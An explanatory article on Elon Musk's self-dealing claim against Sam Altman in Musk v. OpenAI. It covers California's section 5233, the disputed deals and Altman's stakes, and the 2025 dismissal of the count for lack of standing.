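# Elon Musk's self-dealing allegations against Sam Altman in Musk v. OpenAI

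## The lawsuit and the legal meaning of self-dealing

*Musk v. OpenAI*, formally *Musk v. Altman*, is a lawsuit in the federal court for northern California over the conduct of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its leaders. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded the rival AI company xAI, filed it in August 2024. That November he added an allegation of self-dealing, accusing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of steering a charity into deals with companies in which Altman had a personal stake. No court has ruled on whether any of those deals was unlawful self-dealing.

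In ordinary speech, "self-dealing" covers almost any case in which a leader's organisation does business with companies the leader has invested in. California charity law uses the term more narrowly, so an allegation can fit the everyday meaning without meeting the legal definition.

### The people and the corporate structure

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., registered in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Musk co-chaired its board with Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Greg Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept donating until September 2020. In the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) he put his cash gifts at about $44.6 million, while AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* gives roughly $38 million. Shivon Zilis, who joined Musk as a plaintiff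 in November 2024, had advised OpenAI from 2016 and later sat on its board.

The nonprofit's founding certificate dedicated its property irrevocably to charitable purposes and barred any director, officer or private person from benefiting from its income or assets. It also ruled out capital stock, so the nonprofit could not sell shares to investors. Altman and Brockman got around this in March 2019 by launching a company beneath the nonprofit, OpenAI, L.P., with a "capped-profit" design that limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of what they had put in. More companies and funds followed, and Microsoft took a stake in one of them, OpenAI Global, LLC. The nonprofit remained at the top of the structure, but Musk alleges that most of its staff and intellectual property moved to the for-profit entities.

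### From a contract dispute to a self-dealing charge

Musk first sued in state court, filing his *Complaint* (2024) in San Francisco on 29 February. It rested on a "Founding Agreement" under which, he said, OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. It had five causes of action: breach of contract, promissory estoppel (a claim for relying on a broken promise), breach of fiduciary duty, unfair business practices and a demand for an accounting. Chan, Beaty and O'Brien (2024), in *Sam Altman is ‘perverting’ OpenAI’s mission, Elon Musk claims in lawsuit*, described the case as a dispute over whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding aims. Musk mentioned Altman's investments while arguing that the public should see OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy. He alleged that in 2019 OpenAI signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from a start-up in which Altman had invested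 heavily. He did not name the start-up, which his later filings identify as Rain AI. The press noticed the allegation at once, for instance in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*.

Musk withdrew that suit and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Accuses Sam Altman of Mishandling OpenAI in New Suit* (2024) summarised his claim that OpenAI's leaders had manipulated him into co-founding the nonprofit and then drained it of technology and assets. The federal *Complaint* (2024) had fifteen counts, including fraud and racketeering. Its third paragraph alleged "rampant self-dealing", and later passages named the OpenAI Startup Fund, Rain AI, a device venture with the designer Jony Ive and a prospective electricity purchase from Helion Energy. None of the counts relied on the self-dealing statute, and the self-dealing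 allegations instead supported Musk's account of fraud. In October, Fortune (2024) called the suit's chances grim.

The amended complaint of 14 November increased the number of counts to 26, added Zilis and xAI as plaintiffs and Microsoft as a defendant, and made self-dealing a separate cause of action, Count XXIII. On 29 November, the plaintiffs filed the *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024), asking Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop certain conduct before any trial. They had to show that they would probably win or had at least raised serious questions, that they faced irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favoured an order.

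### Section 5233 of the California Corporations Code

The charge in Count XXIII depends on one statute, whose text appears in FindHOALaw's *Corporations Code Section 5233. “Self-Dealing” Transactions; Interested Directors*. A transaction is self-dealing under the statute only if the charity is a party to it, at least one of the charity's directors has a material financial interest in it, and it falls outside the safe harbour, the set of conditions under which the law allows a deal in which a director has a financial interest to stand. The section does not define "material". It covers only directors, so it does not apply to an executive who is not on the board, however large their stake.

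Three kinds of transaction are exempt from the start:

- The board may set a director's pay. A neighbouring section, 5235, which Justia's *2009 California Corporations Code* (2009) prints alongside, deals with that and asks whether the pay was just and reasonable.
- A director may benefit from a charitable programme as one of the people it exists to help, provided the charity approved the transaction in good faith and without favouritism.
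- Small deals are exempt if the director did not actually know of them. The ceiling is $100,000 or one per cent of the charity's gross receipts in the previous year, whichever is lower. Musk's lawyers noted that the nonprofit's 2022 tax return showed revenue of $44,485. If that figure approximates its gross receipts, the ceiling for the following year was about $445.

The safe harbour has three entrances. The simplest is approval by the Attorney General, or by a court in a case to which the Attorney General is a party, and this can come after the deal as well as before it. The usual one is approval by the board, which requires all of the following:

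1. The charity entered the deal for its own benefit.
2. The terms were fair and reasonable to the charity at the time.
3. Before the deal closed, a majority of all directors then in office voted for it in good faith, leaving out the interested director's vote and knowing the material facts about both the deal and the director's stake.
4. The board looked into alternatives and concluded in good faith that reasonable effort would not have produced better terms, or no better terms were in fact available.

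If the full board cannot practicably vote in time, a committee or an authorised person can apply the same standards, and the board must then ratify the decision at its next meeting.

The statute bars any remedy if "the following facts are established", but it does not say who must establish them. Because those facts protect the director, the natural reading is that a director who wants to keep the deal must prove them. A defendant could respond that the definition of self-dealing covers only deals that fail the safe harbour, so a plaintiff must prove more than a financial stake. To guard against that argument, Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman and Brockman had met none of the conditions.

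The Attorney General may sue alone. The charity, a member suing in its name, a director, an officer, or a person to whom the Attorney General has granted "relator" status may sue only if the Attorney General is also a party. Donors and competitors are not among those who may sue.

The time limit for suing over a self-dealing transaction depends on disclosure. If someone files a written notice of the deal and the director's interest with the Attorney General, any suit must be filed within two years. Under a regulation of the California Attorney General, that period starts when the office receives the notice. Without a notice, private parties have three years from the transaction and the Attorney General has ten. Assuming that nobody filed a notice, three years counted back from 14 November 2024 cover only transactions since November 2021. The alleged chip deal of 2019 and the creation of the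 first for-profit entities came earlier. The plaintiffs alleged that Altman and Brockman had concealed their activities, which seems intended to support a request that a court extend the period.

A court that finds self-dealing chooses a remedy that is fair to the charity, weighing any benefit the charity received and whether the director acted in good faith. It can order the director to hand over profits, pay for the use of the charity's property, or return what the charity lost along with any income or appreciation. It can add exemplary damages for fraud or malice. Section 5238 bars a charity from buying insurance to cover a director's violation of section 5233, so the director is meant to pay personally.

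OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, which raises the threshold problem of whether California's self-dealing rules apply to it. The plaintiffs relied on *American Center for Education v. Cavnar*, a 1978 California appellate decision that applied California law to a charity that Californians had founded and run in the state but incorporated elsewhere. The state's Attorney General also holds that out-of-state nonprofits doing business in California are subject to its self-dealing rules, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law*. This enforcement position does not bind a judge, but with *Cavnar* as support, the plaintiffs' argument was respectable.

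### An invented example

Suppose a food bank in Sacramento has seven directors and annual receipts of $5 million. One director, Dana, owns 30 per cent of a firm that offers to lease the food bank cold-storage units for $200,000 a year. The lease would likely count as self-dealing, because the charity is a party to it and Dana has a stake in it that most people would call material. No exclusion applies, since the lease is neither pay nor charitable aid, Dana knows about it, and the price is well above the food bank's ceiling of $50,000.

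In the first version, Dana tells the board about the 30 per cent. The other directors get quotes from two more suppliers, find that both are more expensive, and vote before anyone signs. Four of the six must vote yes, because approval takes a majority of all seven directors in office and Dana's vote does not count (though Dana's presence may count towards a quorum). They record in the minutes what they knew and why they agreed, as Nonprofit Law Blog advises. The lease is not self-dealing, even though Dana will make money from it.

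In the second version, Dana signs the lease for the food bank without disclosing the stake. A rival would have charged $160,000. The safe harbour does not apply because there was no informed vote and better terms were available. A court could make Dana give up the profit on the lease and repay the $40,000 a year that the food bank overpaid. If no one files a notice, Dana's fellow directors have three years to sue, with the Attorney General as a party.

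If Dana's price were the lowest in the city, the deal would still be self-dealing, because the board never voted on it knowing about the stake. But the food bank would have lost little, and a court might order only a small remedy. So what the director told the board, and when, matters a lot in judging a real deal, regardless of the price.

### Counts XXII to XXIV

Musk and Zilis brought three linked counts on behalf of the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. These were derivative claims, meaning that any money recovered would go to the nonprofit and none to Musk or Zilis. OpenAI, Inc. was therefore the injured party in these counts, although it was a defendant in the suit as a whole. Musk and Zilis sued "as members" of the nonprofit, which is contestable because its 2015 certificate provides that it shall have no members.

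| Count | Accused | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| XXII | Altman and Brockman | Breach of a director's duty of good faith and reasonable care |
| XXIII | Altman and Brockman, with the Attorney General joined | Self-dealing under section 5233 |
| XXIV | Microsoft and the for-profit entities | Aiding and abetting the breach of duty to the nonprofit |

In Count XXIII, the plaintiffs base their claim against both men on the creation of the for-profit entities and a March 2023 contract with Stripe. They add claims against Altman alone over alleged contracts with Reddit, Humane, Limitless, Rain AI and Helion, and over the undertaking with Ive. They pleaded most of this "on information and belief", meaning that they believed it but did not know it first-hand.

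The *Verified First Amended Complaint* also identifies the party to the deals in two different ways. Its factual section attributes them to "OpenAI", which a footnote defines as the nonprofit and all the for-profit entities together. Count XXIII describes the same deals as contracts of "OpenAI, Inc.", the charity. The statute applies only where the charity is a party. If a for-profit entity signed a given contract, the plaintiffs needed a further argument for treating the charity as a party too, and the count does not include one.

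They argued that no board vote could count toward the safe harbour because people aligned with Altman and Brockman had "adversely dominated" the board. They counted several directors as aligned with the two men for being technology investors or entrepreneurs. This test is looser than the statute's, which excludes only the vote of a director with a material financial interest in the particular transaction.

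Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, was a defendant for procedural reasons only, and the plaintiffs did not accuse him of anything. Section 5233 makes his office an indispensable party to a private suit. The plaintiffs had asked him to join on their side, but he had not agreed, so they named him as an "involuntary plaintiff, joined as defendant".

### What the plaintiffs asked for

For the nonprofit, the plaintiffs sought damages, an accounting, the voiding of contracts contrary to its charitable purposes, and a constructive trust, under which the defendants would hold their gains for the charity's benefit. Those remedies would have to wait for a judgment, so the plaintiffs asked for four interim orders in their injunction motion. The first three would have barred OpenAI from discouraging investment in its competitors, barred the defendants from profiting from board ties between OpenAI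 and Microsoft, and halted OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit.

The fourth prohibition in the proposed order, on self-dealing, would have barred the defendants from steering OpenAI, Inc., directly or indirectly, into contracts or other dealings with any entity in which "any Defendant" had a material financial stake. This goes much further than section 5233, which is about directors, because "any Defendant" included Microsoft and the for-profit entities themselves. The order also had no exception for deals that disinterested directors had approved on fair terms. Read literally, it might have stopped the nonprofit from dealing with its own subsidiaries, in which Microsoft held an interest. The motion's section on self-dealing was narrower than the order, since it was directed at Altman and left Brockman out.

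### How the charge differs from breach of charitable trust

The self-dealing charge is separate from Musk's better-known claim, breach of charitable trust (Count XX), though press accounts often merge the two. Musk brought Count XX in his own right, as a donor. He argued that he had given money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit developing safe and largely open AI, and that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, Inc. had broken that condition. His main precedent was a 2005 California case in which the court allowed a donor to sue over the terms of a $1 million gift for a chair at UCLA's medical school.

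A breach of trust and self-dealing can each occur without the other. If OpenAI had stayed a pure nonprofit and published all its research, buying chips from a director's company without an informed vote could still have been self-dealing. If it had converted to a for-profit company in which no director owned a share, Musk could still have complained that it broke the terms of his gifts. The charity is among the accused in the trust claim, where the donor's intentions are central, but it is the victim in the self-dealing claim, where those intentions are irrelevant. The two claims are easy to confuse because Musk challenged the creation of the for-profit entities under both and asked for much the same remedies.

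The charitable trust claim also lasted longer than the section 5233 claim. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in May, kept the charitable trust claim as Count XVIII but had no count under section 5233, and Zilis was no longer a plaintiff. In October, OpenAI (2025) moved for summary judgment on four counts, including charitable trust. AI Law Wiki lists that claim as one of two going to trial.

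## The deals in question and what is known about each

The injunction motion listed nine transactions, and the *Verified First Amended Complaint* added a tenth item, the OpenAI Startup Fund. The claims about these deals can be checked against two later sources. On 9 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) answered the complaint paragraph by paragraph for Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI companies. When Altman testified on 12 May 2026, Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), the list gave the value of Altman's holding in each company at 31 December 2025.

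| Item | Allegation in 2024 | OpenAI's answer | Later evidence of Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit entities | Altman holds material interests in them | Denies | No direct equity; a small indirect stake |
| Conversion to a for-profit | Altman plans to give himself equity | Denies | Still no direct equity in October 2026 |
| Startup Fund | Altman controls it and stands to profit | Denies | Legal owner until 2024; no personal profit shown |
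| Helion | OpenAI is negotiating to buy electricity | Denies | About a third of the company |
| Reddit | Content licence of May 2024; 7.6% stake | Denies the 7.6% figure | Over $600 million at the 2024 flotation; sold by the end of 2025 |
| Stripe | Payment processor from March 2023 | Denies | $633 million |
| Rain AI | $51 million chip deal in 2019 | Denies | Not on the trial list |
| Humane | 15% stake; devices use OpenAI's software | Admits a stake, denies the rest | On the trial list |
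| Limitless | Stake; devices use OpenAI's software | Admits a stake, denies the rest | Not on the trial list |
| Venture with Jony Ive | Joint device company using OpenAI's technology | Denies | No personal stake shown |

Almost every paragraph on the deals in the complaint rests on "information and belief" rather than firsthand knowledge. The *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* restated several of these allegations in firmer terms. The complaint alleged that Humane and Limitless planned to run their devices on OpenAI's software, but the motion said both had "contracted" to do so. The complaint also alleged that Altman stood to make billions from OpenAI's for-profit business, and the motion cited that paragraph for the claim that he "expressly plans" to give himself a financial interest. The Rain AI allegation had already changed before the motion, from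 a letter of intent in Musk's first complaint to a signed deal in the amended one.

OpenAI's answer formally responds only to the charitable trust claim, and most of its replies are the single word "Denied". Federal pleading rules require a defendant to admit any true part of an allegation, which is presumably why OpenAI admitted that Altman had invested in Humane and Limitless. It gave no reasons for its other denials, and at least one, on Stripe, is hard to reconcile with what Altman later said in court.

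### Altman's stake in OpenAI itself

Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The complaint called such statements misleading and alleged that he, or an entity he owned or controlled, did hold some. *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (Business Today, 2026) reported that he had no direct equity and earned a salary of $66,000 in 2024. He described his indirect interest, held through an old Y Combinator investment, as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" in an interview covered by *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026). He also said that going without shares had been a mistake because people distrusted it.

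His answer to the Senate was therefore true of shares in his own name but incomplete about the rest. Whether the omission matters depends partly on the size of the omitted stake, which he did not give. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion. At that price, a ten-thousandth of the company would be worth about $85 million, so even a tiny percentage can be material to the person who holds it.

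The evidence against Brockman is much stronger on this point. In a letter to Altman about conflicts of interest, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a report that Brockman had disclosed a stake of nearly $30 billion in OpenAI. Yet the motion accused only Altman of self-dealing, though his known interest in the for-profit entities is far smaller.

The prediction about the conversion has not come true so far. OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, according to the National Law Review, and nearly a year later Altman still had no direct shares. The nonprofit received 26 per cent of the equity and a special class of share that lets it control the board (Bracy, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, 2026). The directors could still grant Altman stock. If OpenAI goes public, its prospectus will have to disclose executives' holdings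 and related-party transactions, but the draft it filed in June 2026 was confidential (Axios, *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*, 2026).

The Startup Fund is a more awkward case for Altman. The complaint alleged that he had named himself manager of the $175.25 million fund, controlled it and stood to profit from it. Some of the money came from outside investors. Fortune (2023) found that the University of Michigan's endowment had invested in the fund, in OpenAI directly and in Altman's personal venture firm.

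Altman was the fund's legal owner until spring 2024, when OpenAI transferred control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund. OpenAI called the earlier arrangement temporary and said that Altman had no financial interest in it. The transfer explains how OpenAI could deny in 2025 that Altman "controls" the fund, but not the denial that he had named himself manager, unless the dispute was over who appointed him. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had not told the board he owned the fund. Legal ownership without a share of the profits might not be a material financial interest under section 5233, but a board would still expect to be told about it.

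### Helion

Altman's largest known stake in a company that deals with OpenAI is in Helion, a fusion start-up. Reports value the same holding at between $1.6 billion and nearly $2 billion. GeekWire put it at roughly a third of the company, worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave $1.6 billion and Reuters $1.7 billion, which look like that figure rounded down and up. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports the highest figure, from Altman's testimony that he had a stake of nearly $2 billion. A third of Helion at its $5.4 billion valuation would be $1.8 billion, so loose rounding could explain the higher figure too.

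Altman's stake in Helion has since grown in value. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese article very hostile to Altman, reports that Helion reached a valuation of $15.5 billion in June 2026 and puts his share at $4.1 billion or more.

Altman invested in Helion in 2015, became its chairman that year and added $375 million in 2021. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the idea. The two companies signed an agreement in 2024 that gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy power in the future. They signed another in March 2026, the month Altman left Helion's board, and he said he did not know that agreement's details. OpenAI has never bought or received any electricity from Helion.

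Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times the existing one, according to the House Oversight Committee, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Some employees avoided the internal chat channel about the proposal because they feared their comments would end up in court. According to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), OpenAI refused to invest but obtained rights to as much as 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion used that deal to attract other investors.

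The 2024 allegation was broadly right about Helion, although the agreement OpenAI signed that year was closer to an option than a purchase. OpenAI has no obvious loss, since it has not paid for any power. Altman could still gain, because Helion has no revenue and a promise of future demand from one of the world's largest buyers of computing power makes its shares easier to sell. Section 5233 lets a court take a director's profits, so a claim would not fail just because OpenAI lost nothing.

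Altman's defence is that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign the 2024 agreement. When Molo asked what the recusal meant, Altman said it covered the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms. That left him free to propose and recommend the deal. He also acknowledged that securing energy and computing power was a huge part of his work at OpenAI. He did this work while chairing a company that hoped to sell energy.

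The complaint's other Helion allegation fails under the statute because the charity was not a party to the deal, regardless of how the deal affected Altman's stake. The complaint alleged that Microsoft, an ally of Altman's, had enriched him in May 2023 by agreeing to buy power from Helion. Fortune (2023) reported that the agreement called for fusion electricity by 2028, though nobody was producing any at the time.

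### Reddit, Stripe and Rain AI

Altman took part in negotiating OpenAI's $200 million data deal with Reddit, struck in May 2024. Molo questioned him about the deal and said he had an "obvious conflict" in leading the talks. Altman replied that the deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. He said that the board was to approve any final terms and that he had other people in the room. He called this a "standard corporate recusal", though most people would not describe negotiating a contract as recusal. Informed approval by the board could still bring the deal within the safe harbour.

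The plaintiffs gave two very different figures for Altman's gain. In the complaint, they said that Reddit's shares rose 10 per cent after the announcement, adding $69 million to his stake. In their motion two weeks later, they said the deal had earned him hundreds of millions. The complaint's figures imply that his stake had been worth about $690 million before the rise, which is fairly close to the value of more than $600 million that Reuters took from securities filings when Reddit went public.

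The most likely source of the larger figure is a second jump in Reddit's share price, of more than 40 per cent, in October 2024, after the company reported its first profit since going public. Forty per cent of $759 million is about $300 million. But investors were reacting to a whole quarter's results, and the complaint asserted, without support, that the OpenAI licence was largely responsible for them. The $69 million figure is the better estimate of Altman's gain from the deal, although it also depends on attributing the whole rise to the licence. OpenAI said it did not know enough to confirm either rise.

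In the motion, the plaintiffs also contrasted Reddit with The New York Times, which had no licence from OpenAI and was suing it, and suggested that Altman refused to license content from companies he had no stake in. OpenAI admitted the facts about the newspaper, but the inference is weak. As Dina mentions, OpenAI has a content deal with Condé Nast, the publisher of Vanity Fair, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Altman had a stake in Condé Nast.

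OpenAI's answer looks worst on Stripe. It flatly denied the allegation that by March 2023 it had selected Stripe, in which Altman and Brockman had significant interests, to process its payments. In court, Altman confirmed a stake of about $600 million ($633 million on the trial list) and agreed that Stripe had a deal with OpenAI. The denial may have been based on the date or the size of Brockman's holding. Even so, the conflict is probably milder than the one over Helion. Stripe is an established company with many customers, so OpenAI's fees would affect the value of Altman's shares much less than a large power agreement affects the value of Helion, which has no revenue.

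The Rain AI allegation is the weakest of those involving suppliers. Press reports in late 2023 described the letter of intent as non-binding, so there may never have been a transaction for section 5233 to apply to. OpenAI denied that Altman had caused it to sign a $51 million deal, and Rain AI was not on the list of companies that Molo showed in court.

### The device companies

Unlike the suppliers, Humane and Limitless would pay OpenAI. A charity that sells to a director's company loses only if it charges too little or gives away something valuable, such as early access. The plaintiffs alleged that holding companies under Altman's control owned 15 per cent of Humane, more than either founder, but they admitted that they did not know when he had invested in Limitless. They did not allege that either company received a discount. Humane's place on the trial list confirms that it did business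 with OpenAI but does not show the terms.

The venture with Ive was barely a transaction in 2024. The complaint alleged that Ive and Altman had made plans by September 2023 to launch a device company, and Count XXIII asserted that Altman held a substantial stake in it. OpenAI denied the plans in April 2025. Six weeks later it announced that it would buy io, Ive's hardware company, in a share deal worth about $6.5 billion, so the plaintiffs had evidently been right that something was under way. But no personal stake for Altman has been established, and without one the purchase is an ordinary acquisition under section 5233. Io's absence from the trial list doesn't show whether he had a stake, because OpenAI owned the company by then.

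### Companies that came up only later

The trial list included several companies that the 2024 filings had not mentioned. Of these, the chip maker Cerebras drew the most attention. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) named it alongside Stripe and Helion among the dealings that Musk's lawyers highlighted. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with Cerebras, and Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025. The Chinese article says the stake rose more than sixfold in the following half-year, which would make it about $20 million. Altman's personal interest is small compared with the size of the contract, almost the reverse of Helion.

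Altman also held a $258 million stake in Retro Biosciences, an anti-ageing company, and smaller stakes in Lattice, Formation Bio and Software Applications. GeekWire relayed a report that in summer 2025 he had approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker backed by his family office, about building data centres in space with OpenAI. These dealings are relevant to whether Altman had a pattern of self-dealing, but they cannot show that the specific 2024 allegations were true.

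### Which OpenAI company made the contracts

Section 5233 requires the nonprofit to have been a party to the deal, but for most of these deals the public record doesn't show whether it was. Like the complaint, the testimony and press reports generally refer to "OpenAI" without specifying which company signed. By the time of the Stripe and Reddit deals, the for-profit entities ran the business. OpenAI admitted the nonprofit's 2022 revenue, which was tiny. An organisation of that size is unlikely to have paid $200 million for Reddit's data or collected licence fees from Humane, so the contracting party was probably a for-profit entity in each case.

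The clearest exception is the creation of the for-profit entities. OpenAI admitted that the nonprofit had contributed "tangible and intangible assets" to OpenAI, L.P. in 2019, so the charity was a party to at least that transfer. This is inconvenient for the charge against Altman because his known interest in that deal is the small one he held through Y Combinator, and the charity's role is doubtful in the deals where he had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

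Altman was also not a director from 17 November 2023 until March 2024. This gap does not affect the Reddit deal of May 2024, but it could put the Helion agreement outside the statute if the companies signed it early that year.

### What the directors knew and approved

The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman testified he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. But The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the House Oversight Committee, reported that some of the directors who dismissed him in 2023 had been troubled by how little they knew about his investments and could not tell how he might benefit from deals he pursued for OpenAI.

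Their testimony at trial was more general. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said the dismissal had no single cause. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributed much the same account to former board members. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who also voted to remove Altman, confirmed that he wrote a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying", but the memo was about how Altman managed his executives. Altman answered that there had been misunderstandings and that he was "not trying to deceive the board". This evidence damages his general credibility more than it proves that he hid a particular deal, and Toner's statement about the Startup Fund remains the most specific complaint.

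The directors clearly knew something about the Helion agreement, but it is uncertain whether they knew the size of Altman's stake when they considered it. Altman says he brought them the idea himself in 2022. According to the motion, Zilis, who sat on the board until March 2023, told directors of her concerns about it. At trial she called fusion speculative and the agreement hard to understand, according to 新智元. Zilis was also a director when OpenAI allegedly chose Stripe, but the complaint does not specify whether the board voted on that contract.

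Besides his interest in Stripe, Brockman holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. If he already had these holdings before he left the board in November 2023, he may have had a financial interest in any deals he voted on, which he was supposed to judge independently.

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new directors had the law firm WilmerHale review his dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. The firm concluded that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board and that his conduct did not require his removal. It found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and business partners. The summary did not discuss Altman's outside investments.

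The new board restored Altman's seat and adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy at the same time, with an audit committee to review the interests of directors and officers. The Reddit deal came two months later and should have been an early test of the policy. But OpenAI has not published the policy's details, and the public evidence that the board controlled the deal's final terms is Altman's own testimony.

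## What the court did with the self-dealing charge

Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the self-dealing charge in March 2025, less than four months after Musk and Zilis brought it. She did so because section 5233 did not allow either of them to sue, and she did not examine any of Altman's deals. A jury heard evidence about some of the deals in 2026 as part of Musk's other claims, which failed because he had filed them too late.

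### Whether former members could sue

In 2024 neither Musk nor Zilis was a director or officer of OpenAI, and the Attorney General had not granted them relator status. Under the statute, they could therefore sue only as members of the nonprofit, in its name. Section 5710 of the Corporations Code requires the plaintiff in such a suit to allege that he or she was a member when at least part of the deal took place, and to describe any effort to make the board act or explain why there was none.

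In the *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Musk's lawyers relied heavily on the statute's use of the past tense. They argued that a legislature that wanted to exclude former members would have written "current member". They added that members choose a charity's directors and so keep an interest in what happened while they were members.

This is a strained reading. Section 5710 restricts suits by "any member", and the requirement of past membership looks like an additional condition for current members. It stops someone from joining a charity to sue over old events, but doesn't obviously give rights to former members.

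The lawyers' best authority was *Turner v. Victoria*, a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court. Someone who sues on behalf of a business corporation must normally have been a shareholder at the time of the deal and remain one throughout the case. The court relaxed the second requirement for charities, so a director who loses their seat after suing can continue the case. But when Musk brought the self-dealing count, he had been off the board for more than six years and Zilis for about 20 months.

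The *Turner* court also noted that the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, would let some former directors sue if they had lost their seats for trying to correct the alleged harm. Musk and Zilis said they had left to avoid having the kinds of conflicts that Altman pursued, which is rather different from losing their seats for objecting to someone else's.

Even if former members could sue, their membership dates would have ruled out much of the charge. Musk said he was a member until February 2018, and Zilis said she was one from March 2019 to March 2023.

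| Transaction | Date given by the plaintiffs | While Musk was a member? | While Zilis was a member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit entities | From 2018 | Planning only | Yes, for the later ones |
| Rain AI | 2019 | No | Uncertain |
| Humane | Altman's stake from 2020 | No | Yes, according to the motion |
| Limitless | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Stripe | About 14 March 2023 | No | Yes, by 17 days at most |
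| Venture with Jony Ive | From September 2023 | No | No |
| Reddit | May 2024 | No | No |
| Helion | Still in preparation in November 2024 | No | Not the agreement |
| Conversion to a for-profit | Under way in November 2024 | No | No |

Musk's own time on the board therefore overlapped with almost none of the disputed dealings. His lawyers said only that he was a director when Altman and Brockman first planned the for-profit entities. For everything else, standing depended on Zilis's time on the board. In a footnote, the lawyers largely conceded that neither plaintiff could challenge the Reddit deal in the ordinary way, unless discovery showed that negotiations had begun much earlier. They kept Reddit in the motion as evidence that the misconduct was continuing, and asked the judge to grant standing on grounds of fairness. The plaintiffs might later have had an argument for standing over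 the Helion deal, because Altman testified in 2026 that he had raised the idea with the board in late 2022, when Zilis was a director. But they would have had to persuade a court that a proposal was "part" of an agreement signed in 2024.

The three-year limit on private suits narrows the list further. If nobody had filed a notice, the period reached back to November 2021 and overlapped with Zilis's membership by about 16 months. Stripe's is the only outside contract known to date from those months. Any for-profit entities that OpenAI created in that time would also qualify, and the Humane contract might, depending on when the companies signed it. Of the nine dealings listed in the motion, perhaps two or three were open to challenge on the plaintiffs' own theory of standing, unless a court extended the period because of concealment.

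### The order of 4 March 2025

Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the injunction in early February. She was unimpressed by its breadth, telling Musk's lawyers that their wording "would effectively have me running the business", Law360 reported in *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*. She rejected all four requests a month later in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

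The judge spent about a page on self-dealing. She went through the statute's list of permitted plaintiffs and found that Musk and Zilis could qualify only as members. She remarked that they had spent "considerable paper" on section 5710, then rejected the argument in two sentences because they were not current members and possibly having been members once was "insufficient as a matter of law". She did not discuss *Turner* or the request for standing on grounds of fairness. She also did not set out OpenAI's side of the membership argument, although OpenAI had filed an opposition to the injunction. She denied the injunction and, in footnote 13, also granted the pending motion to dismiss Count XXIII.

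Fortune (2025) correctly described this as a ruling on who could complain. Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether Altman had a material interest in any company, whether the nonprofit was a party to any of the contracts, or whether the board had approved them. She also left open whether Musk and Zilis had ever been members, even though the certificate barred members.

By contrast, the judge found Musk's standing on the charitable trust claim sufficient for the purposes of the motion. Section 5142, which governs that claim, allows suits by people with a contractual or property interest in a charity's assets, and she noted a modern trend towards letting donors enforce the terms of their gifts. Musk lacked standing on the self-dealing claim because section 5233 limits who can sue to a closed list that doesn't include donors.

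After accepting that Musk had standing, the judge weighed the evidence on the trust claim. Musk had no gift agreement, only emails and social media posts. In a September 2017 email, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI pointed to evidence that Musk had himself considered turning it into a for-profit. The judge called his chance of success a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. But she accepted that using public money to fund a charity's conversion into a business would cause irreparable harm, and offered an early trial on that claim. She expressed no view on the merits of the self-dealing charge, although observers sometimes apply the "toss-up" remark to the whole lawsuit.

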